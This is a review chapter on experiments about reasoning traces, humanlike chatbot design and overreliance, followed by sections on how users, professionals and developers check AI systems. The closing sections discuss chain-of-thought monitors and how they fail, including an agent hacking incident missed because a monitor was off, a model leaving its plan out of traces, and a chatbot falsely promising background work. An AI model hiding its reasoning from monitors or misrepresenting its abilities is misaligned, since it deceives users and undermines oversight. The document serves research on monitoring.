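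## Experiments on visible thinking and humanlike chatbots

The humanlike wording of a reasoning trace is part of what it discloses, so when readers accept a wrong answer, it is hard to tell whether they were convinced by the reasoning or by the impression that somebody was thinking it through. Most experiments have varied only part of this combination. In some, researchers displayed "thinking" that contained no reasoning, and in others they changed a chatbot's tone, face or description but not its arguments.

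### Humanlikeness and authority

Lack and colleagues offer a theory of how humanlike traces affect people's judgment, but no experiment of their own. They argue that seeing a machine as humanlike makes it possible to hand it a decision, but gives no one a reason to. Everyone knows that other people have minds, yet few of us would ask a random stranger to calculate a drug dose. People defer only if they also believe that the machine knows better than they do, which Lack and colleagues call epistemic authority.

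In their view, language models get this authority from two sources. People have long expected machines to be precise and objective, and a trace adds the appearance of understanding. Someone who believes in both may defer to the model's answer instead of weighing it alongside other evidence. Lack and colleagues cite a medical study in which some participants concluded that "the model must know something I don't" when an AI's explanation contradicted known facts.

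People also defer to machines that don't seem humanlike, such as calculators, which is a difficulty for the theory. Lack and colleagues focus mainly on harder judgments, where people may think that only something with understanding could help. But if impersonal explanations led to just as much deference on those tasks, deference wouldn't require anthropomorphism there either.

Some correlational evidence supports separating humanlikeness from authority. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) had 270 American Reddit users rate an AI assistant. People who thought it was more intelligent also rated its ability, integrity and benevolence more highly. Among people who thought it equally intelligent, those who anthropomorphised it more rated its benevolence more highly, but not reliably its ability or integrity. The researchers also varied whether the assistant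 gave a brief rationale, but doing so didn't reliably make it seem more intelligent.

In their abstract, Lack and colleagues recommend actively discouraging people from asking models for reasons. In their conclusion, they recommend only caution, with limits in high-stakes settings, until someone shows that traces are faithful and help people reject wrong answers. The evidence fits the milder recommendation better. Explanations helped people correct more of the AI's errors on law school logic questions, so discouraging them everywhere would remove real help. But people who read reasoning traces for exam problems still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, so a hospital shouldn't count a displayed trace as a safeguard.

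Expertise may matter too. In dermatology experiments that Lack and colleagues cite, explanations increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice. Lack and colleagues also point out that a trace can faithfully describe how a model reached a wrong answer. They would rather justify a medical AI the way doctors justify a drug, with trials showing that patients do better, even if nobody fully understands how it works.

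### Five seconds of visible thinking

In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) tested how displayed thinking changes people's impressions of a chatbot. Each of 234 people in the United States told a chatbot about a habit they wanted to improve and about a recent situation that had troubled them. For two of the three groups, a panel showed the chatbot "thinking" for five seconds before it made a suggestion. One group saw emotionally supportive statements promising empathy and a safe environment. Another saw expert-sounding statements promising evidence-based strategies and insights from psychological studies. The third group saw no thinking.

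The researchers had a language model write these displays as one or two first-person sentences about the chatbot's values and intentions, and told it not to describe the exact reply. They then used the same prompt to produce the advice for all three groups. The displays therefore weren't reasoning traces, and a promise to rely on psychological studies gave users no information about how the model had produced its suggestion.

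| Average rating | Emotional thinking | Expert thinking | No thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional responsiveness (0 to 100) | 49.1 | 39.2 | 35.2 |
| Understanding and trust (0 to 100) | 65.4 | 71.6 | 61.7 |
| Overall empathy (0 to 100) | 55.6 | 52.2 | 45.8 |
| Warmth (1 to 7) | 4.71 | 4.22 | 4.01 |
| Competence (1 to 7) | 5.29 | 5.58 | 5.19 |

Compared with showing no thinking, the emotional statements made the chatbot seem warmer and more empathetic. The expert statements raised the score for understanding and trust by about 10 points (p = 0.03), but only one of the four questions behind that score was about trust. The other three were about whether the chatbot understood the person's goals, needs and intentions. Ratings of competence didn't differ reliably (p = 0.14). Cox and colleagues say people saw the expert version as competent, but base this on written comments.

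Those comments suggest that some people treated the statements as evidence. One participant wrote of the expert version, "It affirmed that its information was based on what it considered reliable sources". Another said the pause for thought made the conversation feel "more real and human". Some found the emotional version patronising or fake. One person was disappointed because the thinking had led them to expect more empathetic advice than they got.

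The group without thinking had no panel and no five-second wait, so the delay alone may have made the chatbot seem more attentive. Comparing the two kinds of thinking avoids this problem, and the emotional statements still raised emotional responsiveness by 10 points more than the expert ones (p = 0.047). A panel that read "Preparing a suggestion" would have shown how much of the remaining effect came from the wait. The researchers also didn't plant any bad advice, so we can't tell whether people who felt better understood would have been slower to notice it.

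### Icons, inner reflections and conversation

Cox and colleagues describe two experiments with smaller cues. Göldi and colleagues used a brain icon and statements such as "I believe that the user stated..." to signal that a chatbot was thinking, and people felt more strongly that the system had behaved as they expected. Schmidmaier and colleagues replaced the typing indicator of a mental health chatbot with brief inner reflections, such as "That makes me sad", and people found the chatbot more empathetic. A reflection like this attributes an emotion to the software without explaining how it chose its reply, so it is much more a humanlike feature than a form of disclosure.

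An experiment by He and colleagues, which Cox and colleagues also describe, comes closer to testing judgment. In a loan approval task, people who got explanations through a conversation understood and trusted the AI more than people who got them in a more traditional format, but their better understanding didn't keep them from relying too much on its recommendations. The humanlike tone may not have been the cause, though, because a conversation also changes what people read and in what order.

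Pang and colleagues found that letting people inspect and edit a model's reasoning in a diagram made them feel more in control and more aware of the assumptions behind it.

### Calling a language model a companion or a machine

People may form beliefs about a chatbot's mind before they use it. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed three groups of Americans a video of less than five minutes. Each group's video presented language models differently, as companions, tools or machines. A fourth group saw no video. All 470 participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

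The average was 2.76 after the companion video and 2.40 in the other groups. The video raised ratings of cognitive and emotional capacities but not of bodily ones. Even after the video, the average for emotional capacities was only 2.15. Descriptions of a single AI can have a similar effect. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 2,702 people, who saw more of a mind in an AI described as sentient.

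Seeing more of a mind in language models didn't make people trust them more. Trust in their output averaged 4.31 after the companion video and 4.77 after the tool video. Similarly, *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports that humanlike design increased anthropomorphism across cultures but didn't significantly increase self-reported or behavioral trust.

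In a second experiment, 604 people watched the same videos or none and answered eight factual questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones contained a contradiction, such as a statement that people can dive at a sunken city followed by one that diving there is completely banned.

People chose the same answer as Theta 76.6 percent of the time after the companion video, 75.1 percent after the machine video, 74.4 percent after the tool video and 75.8 percent without a video. With about 1,200 answers per group, the margin of error for the difference between any two groups is at least 3.4 points, so the companion video might have raised reliance by a few points, but probably not by much more.

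The machine video did make people more sensitive to contradictions. Those who watched it agreed with 87 percent of Theta's consistent answers and 57 percent of its contradictory ones, a drop of 30 points, compared with 23 points for participants as a whole. The video explained how language models generate text, so it disclosed how the technology works as well as describing it in unglamorous terms. It may have taught people that fluent text can be unreliable.

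But half of the contradictory answers were right, so rejecting more of them wouldn't necessarily make people more accurate. Participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, and agreed with 71 percent of Theta's right answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones. The questions were deliberately obscure, and participants may have already shared the misconceptions in the wrong answers.

### Warm answers and wrong answers

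In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested whether a friendly tone stops people from checking a chatbot's answers. They gave 199 people six difficult factual questions with four options each and showed them a chatbot's answers, three of which were wrong. Some participants saw neutral answers. Others saw the same answers with emojis, emotional language, the opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly offer to explore the topic further. Everyone could use search engines or other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

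Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked. That seemed to depend mostly on the person. Eighty-two participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Participants who trusted chatbots more in general were less likely to check.

However, people agreed with the warm chatbot more often when it was wrong (p = 0.03). The estimated effect was 0.72 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.05:

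new odds = old odds × e^0.72

Suppose a person would accept a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot 40 percent of the time, which is odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67. With the warm chatbot, the odds would rise to 1.37, or 58 percent of the time. The margin of error runs from 42 to 72 percent, so the effect could be tiny or very large.

Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases reliance by making people agree with wrong answers. But the estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost the same, at 0.66, and only just missed significance (p = 0.057). A simpler interpretation is that warmth makes people slightly more willing to accept whatever the chatbot says. This would help users if the chatbot is accurate and harm them if it isn't.

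When the chatbot was wrong, warmth didn't detectably reduce people's accuracy. Someone who rejects a wrong answer can still choose another wrong one, so agreement with the chatbot and accuracy don't have to change together. The study was also too small to rule out harm, because its results are compatible with warmth cutting the odds of a correct answer by more than half. People rated the neutral chatbot 4.78 out of 7 for warmth and the warm one 5.66, so the experiment didn't include a chatbot that people found cold.

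### Warmth combined with the user's background

In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), the same team then combined warmth with explanations that referred to the user's work, studies or hobbies. In the experiment, 407 people in the UK read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. They decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended, and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. An AI assistant then argued against the experts. It used the same arguments with everyone, but its tone was either warm or neutral, and its explanations either did or didn't refer to the user's background.

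The plain assistant, with a neutral tone and no personal references, reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Warmth alone weakened this effect by 7.2 points, and personal references alone weakened it by 7.1. An assistant with both features was only about 3 points less persuasive than the plain one, compared with about 14 if the two effects had added up, so the interaction was about 11 points (p = 0.02). Personal references may seem natural from a friendly assistant but odd from a neutral one.

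This result needs replication. The study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a standardised interaction of 0.24, but the one it found was 0.20. When a study has too few participants to detect an effect reliably, it tends to overestimate the effects it does detect.

People's decisions hardly depended on the assistant's style. Of those who had first approved the budget, between 54 and 60 percent rejected it after talking to the assistant, whichever version they used. There was no group without an assistant, so we can't rule out that some would have changed their minds on a second look anyway. The budget decision also had no correct answer, so we can't tell whether these people relied on the assistant too much.

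People who thought the assistant was more competent were more likely to side with it, while emotional trust had no detectable effect on their decisions. Lack and colleagues would predict this if authority drives deference. But people rated the assistant after deciding, so they may have called it competent because it had convinced them.

### Faces and names for AI advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) come closest to the warehouse case in *More Isn't Always Better*, because they presented AI advisers in a more humanlike way while keeping the basis of their explanations the same. Japanese-speaking participants each made 50 predictions about one of three questions: whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. Each time, they made an initial prediction, read advice from three AI models, and then made a final prediction.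 Each model was right 70 percent of the time.

Every piece of advice included an explanation. The researchers used SHAP values to find the three facts that had most influenced a model's prediction, and a language model put them into words. The explanations were tied to the model's actual calculation, much as R5's display was to its program. In the humanlike version, each adviser also had a photo of a face, a name and a conversational tone.

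Accuracy and reliance didn't differ detectably between the plain and humanlike versions. The table shows how often people kept their own correct prediction when most of the advisers were wrong.

| Task | Plain advisers | Humanlike advisers | Difference in points, with margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 38% | 43% | +5 ± 15 |
| Reoffending | 68% | 74% | +6 ± 20 |
| Dating | 58% | 56% | −2 ± 17 |

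The margins are wide because only about 30 people did each task with each version. Combining the three tasks gives a difference of about 3 points in favour of the humanlike advisers, with a margin of 10 points either way. The faces and names probably didn't make people more than 7 points worse at resisting wrong advice, but a smaller loss is possible. The results for the plain advisers came from the team's previous experiment, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Because everyone saw explanations, the study can't show whether humanlike advisers made the explanations more or less useful.

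Humanlike wording can help people catch errors. Tsuchiya and Baba cite research in which first-person expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but...", reduced overreliance. Anyone comparing first-person and impersonal traces therefore has to make sure both express the same amount of doubt.

### An experiment with real traces

No published experiment appears to have shown people first-person and impersonal versions of the same reasoning trace and measured whether they caught errors. In *Do You Trust It... or Check It?*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) gave children partly wrong suggestions from an agent that behaved like a partner, a tool or a mixture of the two. But the study had only 12 children, and only one accepted the suggestion, so it couldn't show whether the agent's style affected how often they accepted errors.

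The four-group test proposed earlier, which varies both the wording and whether people see the trace, would fill this gap. Each person would judge 20 answers, half of them wrong, to problems that most people can check with some effort, such as the law school logic questions. For five of the wrong answers, the trace would contain a mistake. The other five would be caused by a planted hint that does not appear in the trace. Careful readers could catch the first kind by reading the trace, but would have to work on the problem themselves to catch the second.

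The rewriting should preserve warnings, so "Hmm, wait, I may have missed a case" should become "Possible missing case" rather than be deleted. People who aren't taking part in the experiment should confirm that the two versions contain the same steps, express the same confidence and are about the same length.

The main score would be the share of right answers a person accepts minus the share of wrong answers they accept. Someone who accepts everything or rejects everything scores zero. The invented results below show why this matters.

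| Invented result | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonal, answer only | 60% | 50% | 10 |
| Impersonal, with trace | 75% | 45% | 30 |
| First person, answer only | 65% | 55% | 10 |
| First person, with trace, if the style only makes people more agreeable | 80% | 50% | 30 |
| First person, with trace, if the style makes the trace less useful | 80% | 65% | 15 |

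The impersonal trace adds 20 points to the score. If the first-person style only makes people more agreeable, as warmth may have done in *The Decision to Verify*, the first-person trace also adds 20 points and the interaction is zero. In that case, people accept more wrong answers, but the trace helps them just as much to tell right answers from wrong ones. If the style makes the trace less useful, the first-person trace adds only 5 points and the interaction is 15 points. The experimenter should also ask people why they think the model gave its answer and whether they think it has feelings, since the style could change these beliefs without changing the score.

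Individual scores could plausibly have a standard deviation of about 27 points if each person makes 20 judgments. In that case, an 80 percent chance of detecting a 15-point interaction would require about 100 people per group, or 400 in total, by the sample-size formula used for the robot experiments. A 5-point interaction would require about 3,700 people in total, far more than any chatbot experiment above that reports its size.

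A follow-up could test the theory about authority. All participants would see traces, again in first-person or impersonal wording. Half would first read that the system outperforms most law students, and the other half that it often makes mistakes. If Lack and colleagues are right, first-person wording should lead people to accept more wrong answers mainly when they believe the system is an expert. If a supposed expert's impersonal traces were as persuasive as its first-person ones, removing the "I" and the "hmm" would do little to reduce deference.

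## How users and organisations check AI systems in real use

Outside experiments, nobody knows in advance which of an AI system's answers are wrong, and people check them for different reasons. Someone who asks a chatbot about opening hours only has to decide whether to believe the answer. A lawyer who files a document is responsible for everything in it. A company that runs a chatbot has to find failures among millions of conversations that its staff will never read.

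| | Ordinary user | Responsible professional | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to accept an answer | Whether to sign or act on it | Whether to investigate or stop a system |
| Use for a trace | Finding a step or source to check | Finding claims and assumptions to verify independently | Finding any sign of unwanted behaviour |
| Usual view | A summary or status label | Much the same as the user | Raw traces and logs, mostly read by other models |
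| Exposure to humanlike presentation | High | Also high, but with more knowledge and reason to check | Low for staff, unknown for the models that read for them |

Customers may not know whether they are reading a model's raw trace or a summary of it. Palod and colleagues thought that Anthropic, like OpenAI, showed only summaries, but according to *Beyond Training* (2026), one of Anthropic's settings returns the raw trace.

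### How people reply to answers

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 chatbot answers and the replies that followed. The answers came from ShareChat, a collection of conversations that users of several chatbots made public, and WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from people who opted in.

A language model sorted users' replies into checking, challenging and accepting. Suppose a chatbot says that an agency's official notice gives Friday as the deadline for applications. A user who asks "Where does it say that?" is checking, one who replies "The notice says Monday" is challenging, and one who carries on is accepting. About a quarter of replies fitted none of these categories, for instance because the chatbot's answer contained nothing to check. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7 percent of the remaining 368,644 cases. A human reviewer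 agreed with about nine in ten of the model's "checking" and "challenging" labels in a sample, but nobody measured how many such replies the model missed.

Almost a third of the answers referred to research, experts or another authority, but only 1.3 percent included a web address. Some users may have seen links that the records didn't preserve. People more often checked and challenged answers that referred to an authority, included a disclaimer or suggested verification. The ratio of challenges to acceptances was about twice as high after a partial refusal as after comparable answers. These features may not have caused the scepticism, since a difficult question can produce both a cautious answer and a doubtful reply.

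Biswas and Lin found that when the record included a reasoning trace, users in the ShareChat collection leaned towards challenging rather than checking, while those in WildChat leaned towards checking. The two collections cover different models and users, so the study can't show how a visible trace affects scrutiny. Biswas and Lin also didn't measure how humanlike the answers were.

People did not necessarily believe the other 71 percent of answers. "Accepting" an answer only means carrying on without a visible objection. They may have clicked a link, searched the web or asked a colleague, none of which the records would show. The study also omits answers that got no reply. If each of the 98,007 conversations ended with an answer, about one answer in six is missing, and that last answer may be the one the person used.

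### Checking without distrust

Surveys can cover checks that don't appear in a conversation. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 people, most of them students and frequent chatbot users. Two thirds agreed that they double-check a chatbot's information before acting on it, and 37 percent that they generally trust its answers. The correlation between trust and checking was 0.01, with a confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.17.

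Pyae interprets checking as a routine that is compatible with trust. A driver who looks in the mirror before changing lanes doesn't necessarily suspect that a car is there. How often people checked depended on the type of content. 68 percent said they always verify facts, 52 percent said they always verify numbers, and 37 percent said they always verify creative ideas.

Roughly 15 to 20 percent described the chatbot as something like a teammate, friend or mentor, and they often added a reminder to check. One person wrote, "Teammate without judgment but you have to double check with it". Calling a chatbot a companion therefore doesn't show that someone accepts its answers uncritically.

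The survey is weaker evidence about how often people actually check. It measured trust and checking with one question each, and "double-check" could mean anything from consulting a textbook to asking the chatbot if it is sure. When Pyae excluded five people who gave the same response to every item, the correlation between trust and checking became −0.12, which is still compatible with no relationship but also with a modest negative one. *The Decision to Verify* recorded the pages people opened and found that those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check. Habit may explain some checking, but trust probably still matters for some people and tasks.

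### Signs of overreliance in clicks and keystrokes

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of overreliance in what people do while they work. In a controlled experiment with tasks that resembled everyday use, 77 people used a chatbot to help them rank items for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarise a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had planted errors in the chatbot's answers, such as wrong admission prices, and told it to defend them.

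A browser extension logged clicks, scrolling, typing and copying. The researchers grouped similar sequences of actions and compared them with how far the planted errors had affected people's final work. They found five patterns:

- **Copying:** In the trip task, people who relied too much on the chatbot pasted text five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Others pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the result.
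- **Reading the task:** Only people with low or average overreliance showed a period of focused reading near the start.
- **Switching:** In the ranking task, some people went back to the chatbot for each item, while less reliant people read its answer and then ranked the items themselves.
- **Editing:** Less reliant people changed particular words and sentences, while others moved large blocks of text.
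- **Hesitating:** Some people paused, questioned the chatbot and then accepted its answer anyway.

Nine people showed the last pattern. Their questions included "But there is no air on the moon?", which Biswas and Lin would probably have counted as a challenge. One participant said the chatbot "convinced me" after they discussed their disagreement. Someone who visibly questions a chatbot may therefore still accept its error, particularly if they consult no other source.

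Some of these associations follow partly from how the measure works, since anyone who pastes a paragraph containing a false price and leaves it unedited will have an error in their final work. The 15-minute limit on each task may also have encouraged copying. Liu and colleagues say they have too little data for a predictive model. An employer who counted pastes to identify unchecked work would wrongly suspect people who had checked the text elsewhere.

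The researchers didn't vary the chatbot's tone or appearance. One participant who relied heavily on the chatbot called it "she", but that isn't enough to show that seeing it as a person caused the overreliance.

### Professionals and Article 14

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a case that Biswas and Lin cite, a US federal court sanctioned attorneys for submitting court decisions that an AI system had invented. A trace explaining why each decision was relevant would have helped only if it had prompted someone to look the decisions up. A trace is most useful to a professional as a list of claims to verify.

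There is little experimental evidence on how well professionals check AI systems. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance or its failures, and 20 of them used novices.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to interpret the output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, detect faults, override the output and stop the system. These measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though exceptions are possible for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

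People who know about automation bias may still fall for it. In the hiring experiment, participants knew which score the AI lacked, yet seeing its reasoning made them agree with it slightly more often. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. For example, a provider can train a doctor to question a system's advice, but the hospital decides whether the doctor has 30 seconds or 10 minutes to do so.

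Article 14 mentions neither reasoning traces nor humanlike design. A provider might offer a trace to help overseers interpret a system's output, but would need evidence that the trace helps them interpret it correctly.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 14 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered through EU product safety law. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

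Machinery, which would include many warehouse robots, is covered separately by the machinery regulation. The Commission must add requirements reflecting the AI Act's high-risk rules to that regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

### How developers monitor traces and conversations

Developers use language models as monitors to read material that their staff can't. A monitor typically receives a trace, often with a record of the system's actions, and a description of what to look for, such as deleting files without permission. It returns a label or a score, and a person or another program investigates the cases that look serious. In Yan, Zhu and colleagues' *OwlSight* (2026), the operator describes the behaviour of interest in the prompt, so one monitor can cover many kinds of task. The monitor outperformed general-purpose language models on 15,971 traces.

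Researchers can test monitors much as they test faithfulness with planted hints. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes tests in which researchers change a model's input and check whether the monitor can identify why the model's behaviour changed.

But *Chain of Thought Monitorability* points out that a monitor's accuracy isn't enough to show that it will prevent harm. The monitor also has to be running. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said its trace monitor would probably have caught the activity, but the monitor wasn't running.

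According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all reported growing difficulty in monitoring their newest models. They list five conditions for useful monitoring. The model must need a trace to do complex reasoning, and the trace must be readable and faithful. The monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and do so better with the trace than by watching actions alone. None of the three companies publishes the recommended evidence on all five conditions.

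Developers can also look for failures without reading traces. In Sheahan's *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (2026), OpenAI had models search ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood was getting worse. Such conversations were about twice as likely to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, the chatbot repeatedly promised to work in the background and gave delivery times, and the user waited for hours. A human colleague could have done the work, but the chatbot couldn't, and its humanlike wording gave the user a false idea of its abilities.

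This method found some failures that users apparently hadn't noticed, but it starts by looking for users whose mood worsens. It is therefore less likely to catch cases where someone happily accepts a wrong answer from a friendly chatbot.

### What a monitor's success shows

A trace that would mislead a reader can still be useful to a monitor, because the monitor has a narrower task. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a model false hints like the professor hint in Young's tests. In all 22 test cases, a second model, used as the monitor, correctly identified whether the hint had changed the answer. The researchers say this result would justify a university's use of the monitor to flag similar cases in a tutoring chatbot's answers. It wouldn't justify showing students the trace as an account of how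 the chatbot reached its answer, because none of the tests had established that the trace was faithful.

A student who wants to learn a method needs the steps to be correct. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that correct answers to grade-school maths problems often came with invalid reasoning traces. A monitor looking for signs of copied answers could still find them in an invalid trace.

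A monitor can also make use of many incomplete traces. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps towards something forbidden, and each step's trace has a 20 percent chance of revealing the plan. If those chances were independent, the probability that a monitor reading all 20 traces would find nothing is

0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.01

or about 1 percent. In practice, a model that leaves its plan out of one trace may well leave it out of the others, so the real risk would be higher. Still, a user judging one answer has only one trace to read. The developer's difficulty is volume: a monitor that wrongly flags 1 percent of a million harmless conversations produces 10,000 false alarms.

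The monitor's perfect score on 22 cases is weak evidence of what users would understand. Li and colleagues gave the monitor the correct answer, which a student wouldn't have. A simple rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the trace may have added nothing. Testing the monitor with and without the trace would measure how much the trace helps the monitor, but only a test on students could show whether it helps them understand the model better.

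Monitors can also accept convincing mistakes. In a second study by the same researchers, a jury of three models judged analyses of security flaws in computer code. According to one analysis, hidden characters would make a program reserve too little memory for a piece of text. This was wrong because the functions that measured and copied the text all stopped at the same character, but the jury accepted it unanimously. Of 34 incorrect analyses from three models, the jury labelled only 4 as incorrect, even though it had seen a reference answer. With stricter instructions, it rejected almost everything.

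None of these studies tested whether a monitor is less likely to flag a trace when it contains phrases like "hmm" and "let me check". A developer could easily test this by rewriting the same traces in impersonal language and running the monitor again.

Some monitoring tools assess how readable a trace is. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rate whether a person could follow a trace and whether it contains everything that person would need to reach the same answer. Several leading models scored highly. However, the ratings are a model's estimate of what people could follow, and users may see only a summary of the rated trace.
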